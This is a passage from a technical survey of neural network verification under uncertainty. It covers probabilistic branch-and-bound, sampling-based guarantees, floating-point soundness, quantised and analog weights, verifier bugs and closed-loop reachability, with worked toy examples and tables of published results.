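and the engineer compares them with the failure rate the system can tolerate. The rate applies to a single decision. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the toy property fails about once in 4,900 readings. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, a sensor that takes ten readings a second will cause a failure about every eight minutes.

### The same errors, independent or linked

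Now suppose the errors e1 and e2 are each uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3. The worst-case verdict is still "violated". The property fails whenever e2 − e1 is at least 0.5.

The possible pairs of errors form a square with sides of 0.6. The failures fill a triangle in one corner, where e1 is near its lowest value and e2 near its highest. The two short sides of the triangle are 0.1 long, so its area is 0.005, while the area of the square is 0.36. If the errors are independent, every part of the square is equally likely, and the probability of failure is 0.005/0.36, or 1.4 per cent.

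If the engineer knows only each error's own distribution, the probability could be concentrated in some parts of the square. The triangle lies within the strip where e1 is below −0.2, which holds 0.1/0.6 of the probability, so the probability of failure can't exceed 16.7 per cent. It reaches this limit if e2 equals e1 + 0.5 whenever e1 is in the strip, because all those pairs lie on the long side of the triangle, where x1 = x2 and h2 = 0. These values of e2 are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.3, as its own distribution requires, and the remaining values of e1 and e2 can be paired in any way without causing a failure.

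An engineer could pair the remaining values so that the overall correlation between the errors is exactly zero, and the property would still fail 16.7 per cent of the time. A measured correlation of zero therefore doesn't justify using the 1.4 per cent figure.

A physical argument about the sensors can help more. Suppose a low reading on the first sensor never makes a high reading on the second more likely. A failure requires e1 to be in its lowest sixth and e2 in its highest sixth, so its probability is at most 1/6 × 1/6, or 2.8 per cent. If one shared bias causes both errors, the probability of failure is zero.

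*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks. A copula describes how several quantities depend on one another, separately from how each is distributed. An imprecise copula specifies that dependence only partly. The method carries uncertainty about both the distributions and the dependence through each layer, including the dependence that arises when two neurons use the same input.

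### Adding up the settled pieces

For a known distribution, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, adapt the branch-and-bound loop from ordinary verification. Their algorithm starts with the whole input space as one piece and repeats four steps:

1. Take the unsettled pieces with the highest probability.
2. Compute guaranteed limits on the network's output over each one.
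3. If the limits show that the property holds everywhere in a piece, subtract the piece's probability from U. If they show that it fails everywhere, add the probability to L.
4. Split the other pieces in two and return them to the list.

An ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample, but this algorithm needs to find whole regions of counterexamples. The table shows its steps on the toy property with independent errors, where it cuts each range in half.

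| Splits | Proved to hold | Proved to fail | Unsettled | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 to 50% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0% | 6.25% | 0 to 6.25% |
| 7 | 95.31% | 0% | 4.69% | 0 to 4.69% |
| 16 | 97.66% | 0.39% | 1.95% | 0.39 to 2.34% |

The first split is at x1 = 1.0. In the upper half, x1 − x2 is at least 0.2, which settles half of the probability. Later splits are mostly in the corner that contains the triangle. The limits are valid at every stage, so an engineer who can tolerate a probability of 5 per cent could stop after seven splits. If the tolerance exactly equalled the true probability, the algorithm might never reach a decision.

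Every piece is a box because the probability of a box is easy to calculate: for independent inputs, it is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its range. Correlated Gaussian noise needs an added linear layer that turns independent inputs into correlated ones, like the layer for shared sensor bias. Unbounded noise needs no cut-off, because the algorithm splits an unbounded range at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the unbounded part is too unlikely to matter.

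### Speed, and the number of inputs

Boetius and colleagues ran their algorithm on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. One test measured how often three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks break a standard safety property. The last column gives the exact rates computed by an earlier tool, ProVe_SLR, and how long that tool took.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate |
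|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92% | 0.61 to 2.26% | 1.12 to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| 4,9 | 0 to 3.31% | 0 to 1.55% | 0.08 to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| 5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13% | 1.55 to 3.10% | 1.97 to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

Ten seconds of computation is enough to show that network 4,3 fails on less than 3 per cent of the tested input region. Narrowing the range further is slow because the parts still undecided all lie along the boundary between success and failure. The rates also assume that every input in the region is equally likely. Real aircraft encounters are not spread evenly, so 1.43 per cent is a share of the region, not of flights.

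In a second test, on the robustness of one ACAS Xu network, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average over 125 problems. SpaceScanner, an older tool, took 33 minutes per problem on faster hardware, its creators reported. The two tests used different reference inputs, since Boetius and colleagues had to choose theirs at random, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly 100-fold difference in speed.

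The algorithm can also compare probabilities, for example to check whether a hiring network accepts women at a rate at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. On an older set of fairness problems, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the specialised tool FairSquare. On a new set based on US census data, it took under 30 minutes with up to seven input variables but more than an hour with eight, even though the network had only ten neurons.

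Its guarantee is certain only for exact arithmetic, because the program doesn't account for rounding when it adds up probabilities. It also treats the network's weights as fixed. Treating them as random would add a dimension for every weight, which is far more dimensions than the program could split.

Li and colleagues choose the cuts more carefully. Their program samples inputs near the boundary between success and failure, fits a regression tree to them, and cuts along the tree's branches. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, it took between 47 and 386 seconds and left 1.5 to 7.6 per cent of the probability unsettled. A basic branch-and-bound method didn't finish within two hours on any of them, but it always cut the longest side. Boetius and colleagues instead choose cuts by estimating how much each would tighten the limits, so the comparison probably understates what their method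 can do. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues' program left between 8 and 65 per cent of the probability unsettled, and we can conclude very little about the controller when 65 per cent is unsettled.

For images, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) split on ReLUs instead of inputs in *BaB-prob*. They asked whether a network's answer would stay the same with at least 95 per cent probability under small Gaussian noise, and allowed two minutes per problem. The table shows the share of problems each approach settled, with the better of the two *BaB-prob* versions in the last column.

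| Problem | Inputs | Splitting inputs, as Boetius and colleagues do | Splitting ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Questions to a chatbot and other sentences | 30 | 42% | over 99% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 94% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

A piece defined by which ReLUs are on is a many-sided shape, and its probability is hard to calculate exactly in high dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by random sampling, so their results hold only with a statistical confidence, which is above 99.99 per cent for nearly all problems.

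### Guarantees from samples

Sampling can also replace the proof altogether. If n independent random inputs produce no failure, then with 99.9 per cent confidence the probability of failure is below about 6.9/n. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires 6,905 runs without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires about 6.9 million, however many inputs the network has. The confidence level means that if the true probability were above the limit, fewer than one in a thousand such sets of runs would be free of failures.

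**Conformal prediction** uses samples to compute a range for the next output. The earlier comparison of a sensor with a better instrument used its basic form. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger version for whole networks. It fits a simple surrogate to the network, measures the surrogate's errors on fresh samples, and widens the surrogate's set of outputs by one of the largest of those errors. If the widened set contains no forbidden output, the program reports that the property holds.

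The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9 per cent confidence over the choice of samples, the next input drawn from the same distribution has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of producing an output inside the set. This takes 9,230 samples if the program ignores the largest error and uses the second largest. Checking each of three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, took about two minutes.

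Tumlin and colleagues point out that the set may omit the outputs of some inputs. For images, the omitted cases can be very different from the sampled ones. For example, suppose a score adds up the changes in all 8,112 values of a small colour image, and each value can move by up to ε. If the samples are spread evenly over the pixel box, 99.9 per cent of them raise the score by less than about 161ε, but an attacker can raise it by 8,112ε, about fifty times as much. The program reports "UNSAT" for both this probabilistic result and a worst-case proof, so anyone who passes the verdict on should include the two percentages and the sampling distribution.

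**Scenario bounds** apply when a program has fitted some limits to the samples, such as the lowest and highest output. Suppose it adjusts d numbers to satisfy N independent samples, and the fitting problem is convex. The chance that more than a share v of future cases will break the fitted limits is at most

Σ C(N, i)·vⁱ·(1 − v)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. For v = 0.1 per cent and 99.9 per cent confidence, one adjustable number needs 6,905 samples, two need 9,230, and ten need about 22,700. Fitting more numbers therefore takes more data, because a flexible limit can follow the samples too closely.

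*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a closely related result by Samuel Wilks inside a verifier. The verifier estimates the ranges of a network's neurons from samples, which gives much tighter output limits than guaranteed ranges. The paper describes these limits as sound for any input in the region at the chosen confidence. Wilks's result alone is weaker because it allows a small share of inputs to produce values outside the estimated ranges, and a counterexample could be among them.

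**Randomised smoothing**, which the earlier certificates for camera motion relied on, gives a different kind of guarantee. In its basic form, the classifier labels many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and the most common label is the output. If that label's share is at least p, the output stays the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the input, with Φ⁻¹ as in the camera formula.

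The number of noisy copies sampled affects the certified distance only through p. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, then p is at least 99.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the certified distance is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the distance rises only to 3.81σ, so a much larger distance requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

The methods also make different assumptions about future data. Conformal prediction and scenario bounds require future inputs to come from the same distribution as the samples, so a guarantee computed from clear-day samples doesn't cover fog. Smoothing makes no assumption about the distribution of future inputs, and its certificate holds even if an attacker chooses the worst image within the certified distance. But fog usually changes an image by more than that distance, so the certificate usually doesn't cover fog either.

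### Doubt about the distribution

The failure rate depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution. In the toy network, if the errors are independent and their probability density falls linearly from a peak at zero to nothing at ±0.3, the property fails 0.05 per cent of the time. With uniform errors over the same box, it failed 27 times as often. A few hundred measurements might not show which shape is right at the extremes, where the failures occur.

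Distributionally robust verification covers a family of distributions. One common family is

(1 − α)·P + α·Q,

where P is the engineer's best estimate, Q is any distribution at all, and α is the share of cases for which the estimate may be wrong. With uniform errors as P and α = 5 per cent, Q could put all its probability in the failing corner. The limit is then 0.95 × 1.4 + 5, or 6.3 per cent. Once any counterexample exists, the limit can never be lower than α. With α = 100 per cent, the guarantee is an ordinary worst-case proof.

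*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) uses an imprecise neural network to predict how well simulated robots perform from different starting positions. The imprecise network consists of three ordinary networks that each predict the robot's average reward. The highest and lowest predictions are the upper and lower limits. A verifier, Sherlock, searches for the starting position where the limits are furthest apart. The program then runs 200 simulations near that position and retrains the three networks. After 20 rounds, Sherlock finds the lowest predicted reward over the explored regions.

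For every distribution in the family, the true reward is guaranteed to fall within the limits at least 95 per cent of the time on average. The proof assumes that training has fully minimised a loss defined over the worst distribution in the family. Real training can only approximate this, so the experiments are important evidence.

Dutta and colleagues' experiments cover ten standard simulations, from a pendulum with four starting values to a humanoid with 47. They checked the lower limit on reward for each simulation against 20,000 runs, and at least 99.1 per cent of the rewards were above it. They also compared their ranges with those from two forms of conformal prediction, aiming for 95 per cent coverage. Robust conformal prediction widens its ranges to allow for a shift of up to γ between the calibration and test distributions.

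| Method | Below 95% coverage, same distribution | Below 95% coverage, shifted distribution | Narrower ranges than the imprecise network, shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Robust conformal, γ = 0.01 | not tested | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Robust conformal, γ = 0.02 | not tested | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Imprecise network | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |

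The four shortfalls without a shift, all at 93 per cent, are consistent with conformal theory, because its 95 per cent is an average over calibration sets. With a shift, the imprecise network reached the target every time, but so did robust conformal prediction with γ = 0.02, usually with narrower ranges. Unlike robust conformal prediction, the imprecise network doesn't require anyone to guess γ in advance. The shifted test used only one other distribution, with starting positions spread evenly over the whole allowed set, so it provides little evidence about less convenient distributions in the family.

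Some of the extra width comes from a fixed allowance of 0.02 that the method adds to each side of its range, whatever the units of the reward. For the single pendulum, the range was 0.041 wide, about 34 times as wide as the conformal range, and the allowance accounts for 0.04 of that. A smaller allowance would suit that simulation better, but the networks would have to be retrained with a different loss.

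### Choosing a guarantee

The methods differ most in what they assume about the inputs the system will receive.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting inputs | Certain limits on the probability of failure | The stated distribution is correct | Seconds to hours, rising steeply with the number of inputs | A few sensors with well-measured noise |
| Splitting ReLUs | Whether failures stay below a tolerance, usually with over 99.99% confidence | The stated distribution is correct | Up to two minutes per problem in tests, with many larger networks unsettled | Random noise on many inputs |
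| Imprecise copulas | Limits on the probability of failure for every permitted dependence | The true distributions and dependence are among those permitted | Wider limits, up to 16.7% instead of 1.4% in the toy example | Sensors that may share a cause of error |
| Conformal prediction | The next output falls in a set with a chosen probability | Future inputs come from the calibration distribution | 9,230 samples for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence | Large networks in stable conditions |
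| Scenario bounds | At most a chosen share of cases breaks the fitted limits, with a chosen confidence | Samples are independent and come from the future distribution | More samples for every number fitted | Limits fitted to simulations or recorded data |
| Randomised smoothing | The label is the same everywhere within a distance, with a chosen confidence | The input stays within that distance | Thousands of network runs per certificate | Large classifiers facing small pixel attacks |
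| Imprecise networks | Average coverage of at least 95% for a family of distributions | The true distribution is in the family and training has succeeded | 4,200 simulations and repeated verifier runs | Simulated systems whose starting conditions may shift |

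## Rounding, quantisation and changed weights

The proofs described so far treat the network as a fixed formula that a computer evaluates exactly. The deployed program rounds its calculations and may use compressed weights, so it can violate a property that was proved for the formula.

In the toy network, for example, the lowest output over the original rectangle of inputs is 0.4, at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, so the property "y is at least 0.4" holds in exact arithmetic. But a computer using the common double-precision format evaluates (0.7 + 0.2) − (0.7 − 0.2) as 0.39999999999999997, so the property fails.

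### The order of addition

Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2^53 it can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2^53 therefore gives 2^53 again, and the order of a sum affects the result:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

Single precision keeps 24 digits and has the same problem at 2^24, where double precision still gives the right answer.

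A neuron may add up thousands of products, and engineers rarely control the order. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel threads, then combines their partial sums, sometimes in whatever order the threads finish. The order also depends on the software library, the memory size and how many inputs the program processes together. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input on two machines, or on one machine at different times.

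### Proofs about exact arithmetic

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that a guarantee that holds for exact arithmetic need not hold for the deployed program. Many verifiers allow for their own rounding when they compute interval bounds by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up. The resulting range always contains the exact answer, but it may not contain the deployed program's answer.

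For the sum above, for example, a verifier that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gets the range [0, 2], which contains both possible results. A verifier that computes (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 never rounds, so its range is [1, 1]. If the deployed program adds in the first order, it returns 0, which is outside [1, 1].

Szász and colleagues show that such cases exist under any fixed rounding mode if the hardware may add numbers in any order. Straight-line bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness. If the program always adds in one known order, interval bounds are sound as long as the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown, the verifier must find the order that produces the most extreme result, and sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find it. Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method solves it quickly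 in every case.

They also tested eight verifiers on networks designed to deceive them. Every verifier approved at least one network that misbehaved once deployed.

### Rounding without an adversary

In an ordinary network, rounding changes the verdict only if the output comes within a rounding error of the limit, as y did at 0.4. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such cases using a certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic and has been proved correct. It certified roughly 22,500 test images for three normally trained image classifiers. An attack then searched within the standard radius of each image and found no other image that the single-precision program labels differently.

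Murray did find false certificates when allowing artificial starting images and any radius, but their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

This is good evidence that rounding seldom causes harm by accident, at least in single precision and with this type of certifier. The certifier uses a single bound on how fast the output can change anywhere, so it usually underestimates robustness, which leaves a margin that covers rounding errors. A complete verifier can prove properties right up to the true robustness limit, where there is no such margin. The attack could also have missed some failures.

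Rounding matters more when an adversary can alter the weights. In altered versions of the three networks, Murray found false certificates for 24, 204 and 370 ordinary test images at the standard radii, although each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A team that downloads its network from an untrusted source therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than a team that trains its own.

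### Checking the code, fixed-point arithmetic and safety margins

One option is to verify the program itself with a software verifier, which analyses the source code and models each floating-point operation as the processor will carry it out. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these tools on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

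The programs contain errors that a proof about exact arithmetic would miss. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't change the result unless a sum overflows, because every number is stored as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Multiplication still needs rounding, but each rounding adds an error of at most half a step. With a step of 1/256, rounding each of 100 products before adding them gives a total error of at most 0.2, while adding the full products and rounding only the sum gives an error of at most 0.002. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to proofs that hold for the deployed network. Such a proof must also show that no sum overflows,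 which bound propagation can do.

On floating-point hardware, a safety margin can cover the rounding error. When a program adds n products in any order, this error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. Very small numbers need a tiny extra allowance. For 1,000 products, the limit is 0.006 per cent of that sum in single precision and 63 per cent in half precision.

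Murray carries this limit through every layer and certifies an image if

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every competing label. Here m is the winning label's lead over that competitor, as the program computes it, L limits how fast the lead can change, and ε is the radius. E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original image and E₂ bounds it at every other image within the radius. The table shows the share of test images certified for four of the six networks. The last column uses an extra run in double precision to measure the actual rounding at each image, which replaces part of the worst-case allowance.

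| Task | Exact arithmetic | With the margin | With the margin, after measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding allowance grows with the magnitude of the input, and CIFAR-10 images have a large magnitude compared with the radius of 0.141. Network size does not explain the loss, since a network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 percentage points on handwritten characters. The method certified nothing in half precision.

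The margin covers every order of addition, so it resolves the main objection in *No Soundness in the Real World* for hardware that follows the floating-point standard. It does not yet cover specialised chips or operations that software merges for speed, and it applies only to simple fully connected networks. Murray's machine-checked proof assumes one fixed order, so the claim about all orders relies on a standard textbook result.

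### The competition's rule for counterexamples

Rounding also affects counterexamples, because an input close to the limit may violate the property in one program and satisfy it in another. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition therefore allowed small violations of the stated constraints, which could change the property being checked. In the toy network, y stays above 0.3999 throughout the rectangle, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could submit x2 = 0.1999, where y is 0.3998. The organisers could then have to accept both that counterexample and another tool's proof.

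Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the inputs and ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the result was counted as correct and could be used to refute any tool that had claimed a proof. If the output met them only to within 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the result could not count against another tool's proof.

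The reference program also rounds, so borderline cases remain. If it used double precision for both its calculations and the input limits, it would accept (0.7, 0.2) as a counterexample to the true property that y is at least 0.4. A verifier that had correctly proved the property would then lose points.

### Errors in verifiers

Ordinary programming mistakes in the verifier may threaten a proof more than rounding does. To find them, researchers need problems whose answers they already know. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides 26 small networks trained to have 206 hidden counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. Any proof that a verifier reports for one of these problems must be false.

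α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces patches of a picture with their averages. Both tools use the same software library, which wrongly assumed that the patches always sit exactly side by side. Its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of 30 problems on three other networks. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

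That version of Marabou had also reported proofs for every vision transformer problem in the 2023 competition, a result that later turned out to be unsound. ACT's perfect score on such problems in 2026 therefore calls for caution. The pooling error also shows that two verifiers can give the same wrong answer, so a team that wants to check a result with a second tool should choose one that computes its bounds with different code.

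Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false. But Kaulen and colleagues report that every problem in this benchmark had a counterexample in the 2025 competition. A developer who knew this could avoid penalties by making the tool never report a proof on this benchmark.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 problems whose properties are true. Several of the five verifiers they tested wrongly reported violations. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the radius was 99.9 per cent of the largest safe one. In a separate test on false properties, a popular verifier mishandled properties containing "or" and reported false proofs, a more dangerous bug that its developers have corrected.

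The known answers are less certain for 22 of the 225 problems, which use polynomial networks. Troxell and colleagues searched for a violation from 50 random starting points and found none, which is strong evidence that those properties are true but not a proof.

### Quantised weights

When the weights are uncertain, the verification problem needs a second set, W, of possible weights:

For every x in X and every w in W, f(x; w) satisfies P.

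Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, is the most common reason to use such a set. Using b bits gives 2^b levels across a layer's range of weights, and rounding to the nearest level moves a weight by at most half a step, or 1/2^(b+1) of the range. This is about 0.05 per cent for 10 bits, 0.1 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.4 for 7.

Tumlin and colleagues tested these four sizes in NNV3 on a network that reads handwritten digits. They represented the uncertain weights with star sets, which the battery study used for sensor noise. With changes of up to 0.2 per cent in one layer, NNV3 proved that the label stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, while an older method proved this for 13. The other images are undecided because both methods overestimate the range of possible outputs.

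The 69 proofs do not show that an 8-bit version of the network is safe for those images. The test varied the weights of one layer at a time, whereas quantisation usually rounds the weights of every layer. NNV3 also does not model the fixed-point arithmetic often used with quantised weights. A small percentage of the range of a layer's weights can be a large change to a small weight. If the weights run from −1 to 1, 0.2 per cent of the range is 0.004, which is 40 per cent of a weight of 0.01.

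Once the engineer has chosen the rounding, the compressed network has fixed weights, and verifying it directly gives a tighter result than verifying a set of possible weights. Verifying a set is more useful before the rounding is chosen, or when one proof has to cover several compressed versions.

### Analog circuits

An analog chip does arithmetic with electric currents. No two transistors are identical, so two chips programmed with the same weights give different outputs. Unlike quantisation, this variation leaves no single final network to verify.

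Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, model device mismatch as a relative error in each neuron. They multiply the neuron's output by 1 + αε, where ε can take any value from −1 to 1 and α sets the size of the error. The first layer needs a larger α because its circuit has more transistors. They chose the values of α by simulating two connected neurons many times, which took 75 seconds, and then used the same values for whole networks.

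They compared the resulting ranges with detailed simulations of the full circuits.

| Task | Time for circuit simulations | Time to compute ranges | Simulated outputs inside, 1σ | Simulated outputs inside, 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 2.2 hours | 0.27 s | 88.66% | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | 45 hours | 0.76 s | 93.71% | 99.99% |

One standard deviation (1σ) covers about 68 per cent of the variation in the neuron simulations, but the final ranges contain far more of the outputs. This is probably because the verifier assumes the worst combination of errors, which rarely occurs.

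The digit network labelled 87 of 100 images correctly, and the method proved 74 of those labels. The networks are very small, with 8 and 10 hidden neurons. The comparison uses simulated circuits, so it does not show how well the ranges cover manufactured chips, which may also vary in temperature and age. Even at 3σ, a few simulated outputs fall outside the ranges, so the proofs cover nearly all simulated chips but not every possible one.

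### Memory faults, retraining and Bayesian networks

Tumlin and colleagues list hardware faults among the reasons to vary weights, but a flipped memory bit can change a weight much more than they tested. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by anything from 0.4 per cent of the range, for the lowest bit, to half the range, for the highest. In single precision, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38.

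A proof could cover every such fault in one weight by letting that weight take any value its memory can hold, but each weight would need its own proof. The wildfire detector has 92,481 parameters. If each proof took 237 seconds, the average for its fire-intensity proofs, checking one picture would take more than eight months. Memory that automatically corrects single flipped bits is a much more practical solution.

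Retraining also changes the weights, and the old proof applies to the new network only if all the new weights lie inside W. Checking this takes one subtraction per weight. Even brief retraining can change some weights a lot, so the team will usually have to run the verifier again.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and draws its weights from those distributions when it runs. As with noise truncated to a box, proving a property for all weights in a set W shows that it holds with at least the probability that the drawn weights fall in W.

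For example, give the second hidden neuron of the toy network adjustable weights:

h2 = ReLU(a·x1 − b·x2).

Suppose the inputs are exactly (1, 0.5) and the weights a and b are independent and normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. If both weights are within 10 per cent of 1, h2 is at least 0.9 × 1 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Each weight is within that range 95.4 per cent of the time, and both are 91 per cent of the time. This proves that h2 is at least 0.35 with a probability of at least 91 per cent, though the true probability is 99.6 per cent.

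As with the 1,250 noisy pixels, the box must widen as the number of weights grows. To contain all of 1,000 independent weights with 99 per cent probability, it must extend about 4.4 standard deviations either side of the mean, which makes the property harder to prove. Many Bayesian networks also average the outputs of several draws of the weights, and a property of that average needs a separate proof.

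### Input and weight errors together

Proving a property for uncertain inputs, and then separately for uncertain weights, does not prove that it holds when both vary at once. In the same neuron, suppose a and b are nominally 1 and the readings are nominally (1, 0.5).

| What varies | Lowest value of h2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Each input, by up to 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Each weight, by up to 10% | 0.9 × 1 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
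| Inputs and weights together | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.15 |

If the property is that h2 stays above 0.2, both separate proofs succeed and the joint property is false.

Adding the separate losses gives the right answer here, 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.15, but only because two small terms cancel. They don't cancel in the first hidden neuron, h1 = ReLU(a·x1 + b·x2), which is nominally 1.5. Input errors alone can raise it by 0.20 and weight errors alone by 0.15, so adding both to 1.5 gives 1.85. The true maximum is 1.1 × 1.1 + 1.1 × 0.6 = 1.87, because a larger weight also magnifies the input error.

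A joint proof is harder because it multiplies one unknown by another, and many verifiers accept only linear operations on unknowns. The engineer can replace the weight error with an added error large enough to cover it. A 10 per cent error in a changes a·x1 by at most 0.11, since x1 is at most 1.1, and a 10 per cent error in b changes b·x2 by at most 0.06. This gives a lower bound on h2 of 0.30 − 0.11 − 0.06 = 0.13, which is sound but slightly below the true minimum of 0.15.

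In deeper layers, the allowance for each neuron depends on how large its inputs can become, which the verifier can calculate layer by layer. The same query can include rounding as an additional error for each neuron. Tumlin and colleagues instead track input and weight errors separately, which can give tighter bounds but is much slower when the layers are wide or several of them vary at once.

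## Uncertain dynamics and feedback

Except for those with an image generator in the loop, the proofs so far concern a network's output for one input at a time. A controller runs many times a second, and each command moves the machine, which affects the next input. Small errors can add up over hundreds of steps or carry the machine into states the proof doesn't cover. The steering tolerance in the fog study did not account for this feedback.

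Suppose a controller reads a machine's position x, which should be 0, and outputs the command u = −2x. A verifier can prove that, for all x, the command pushes the machine back towards 0. Each command changes the position by 0.1·g·u, where g is the actuator's gain, or strength. If g = 1, the position shrinks by a fifth at every step. If g = 11, every command overshoots, and a machine that starts at 1 moves to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. The machine gets further from 0 at every step, even though the proof about the commands is still correct.

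### The closed loop and its reachable set

A model of the whole loop needs one equation for the controller and one for the machine:

u_k = f(x_k + e_k)

x_{k+1} = D(x_k, u_k, w_k, θ)

Here x_k is the state after k steps, such as a position and a speed, and D describes how the machine moves. The sensing error e_k, the disturbance w_k (such as a gust of wind) and the physical parameters θ (such as mass and friction) can each take any value within stated limits. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) use a continuous-time version of this model in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They point out that any estimate the controller makes can be written as the true state plus an error, provided the limits on e cover every error that occurs in use.

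The reachable set R_k contains every state the machine could be in after k steps. The machine is safe at each of the first K steps if none of the sets R_0 to R_K contains a failure state, such as a collision. A collision could also happen between steps, and Xie and Alanwar (2026) note that checking for this takes an additional calculation (*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*).

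Proofs that cover unlimited time are harder. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a loop will ever reach a given set of states. This holds even when the network's command simply becomes the machine's next state, and the network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Such a network can carry out one step of a simple computer program, so feeding its output back to its input runs the program. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches a given set of states could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, which no algorithm can do.

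Engineers can still prove safety for unlimited time by checking a single step if they find an invariant set, a set of states that no permitted step can leave. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller together with a function whose low values mark out such a set, then check the result with α,β-CROWN. They assume only a bound on the size of the uncertain part's response. If an actuator's error is at most half the command, for example, the proof covers every gain from 0.5 to 1.5, including a gain that changes at every step. The regions they certified were up to 78 times as large as those from a method that also replaces the known nonlinear parts with quadratic limits.

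### Gain, bias and delay in a one-variable loop

Add errors to the first example:

x' = x + 0.1·g·u + w, u = −2(x + e),

where x' is the next state, e is at most 0.1 in either direction and w at most 0.01. Substituting u gives

x' = (1 − 0.2g)·x − 0.2g·e + w.

With g = 1, the size of x' is at most 0.8 times the size of x, plus 0.03. If x is within 0.15 of 0, so is x', because 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.15. If x is further from 0, the excess over 0.15 shrinks by at least a fifth at each step, so a machine that starts at 1 is within 0.16 of 0 after 20 steps.

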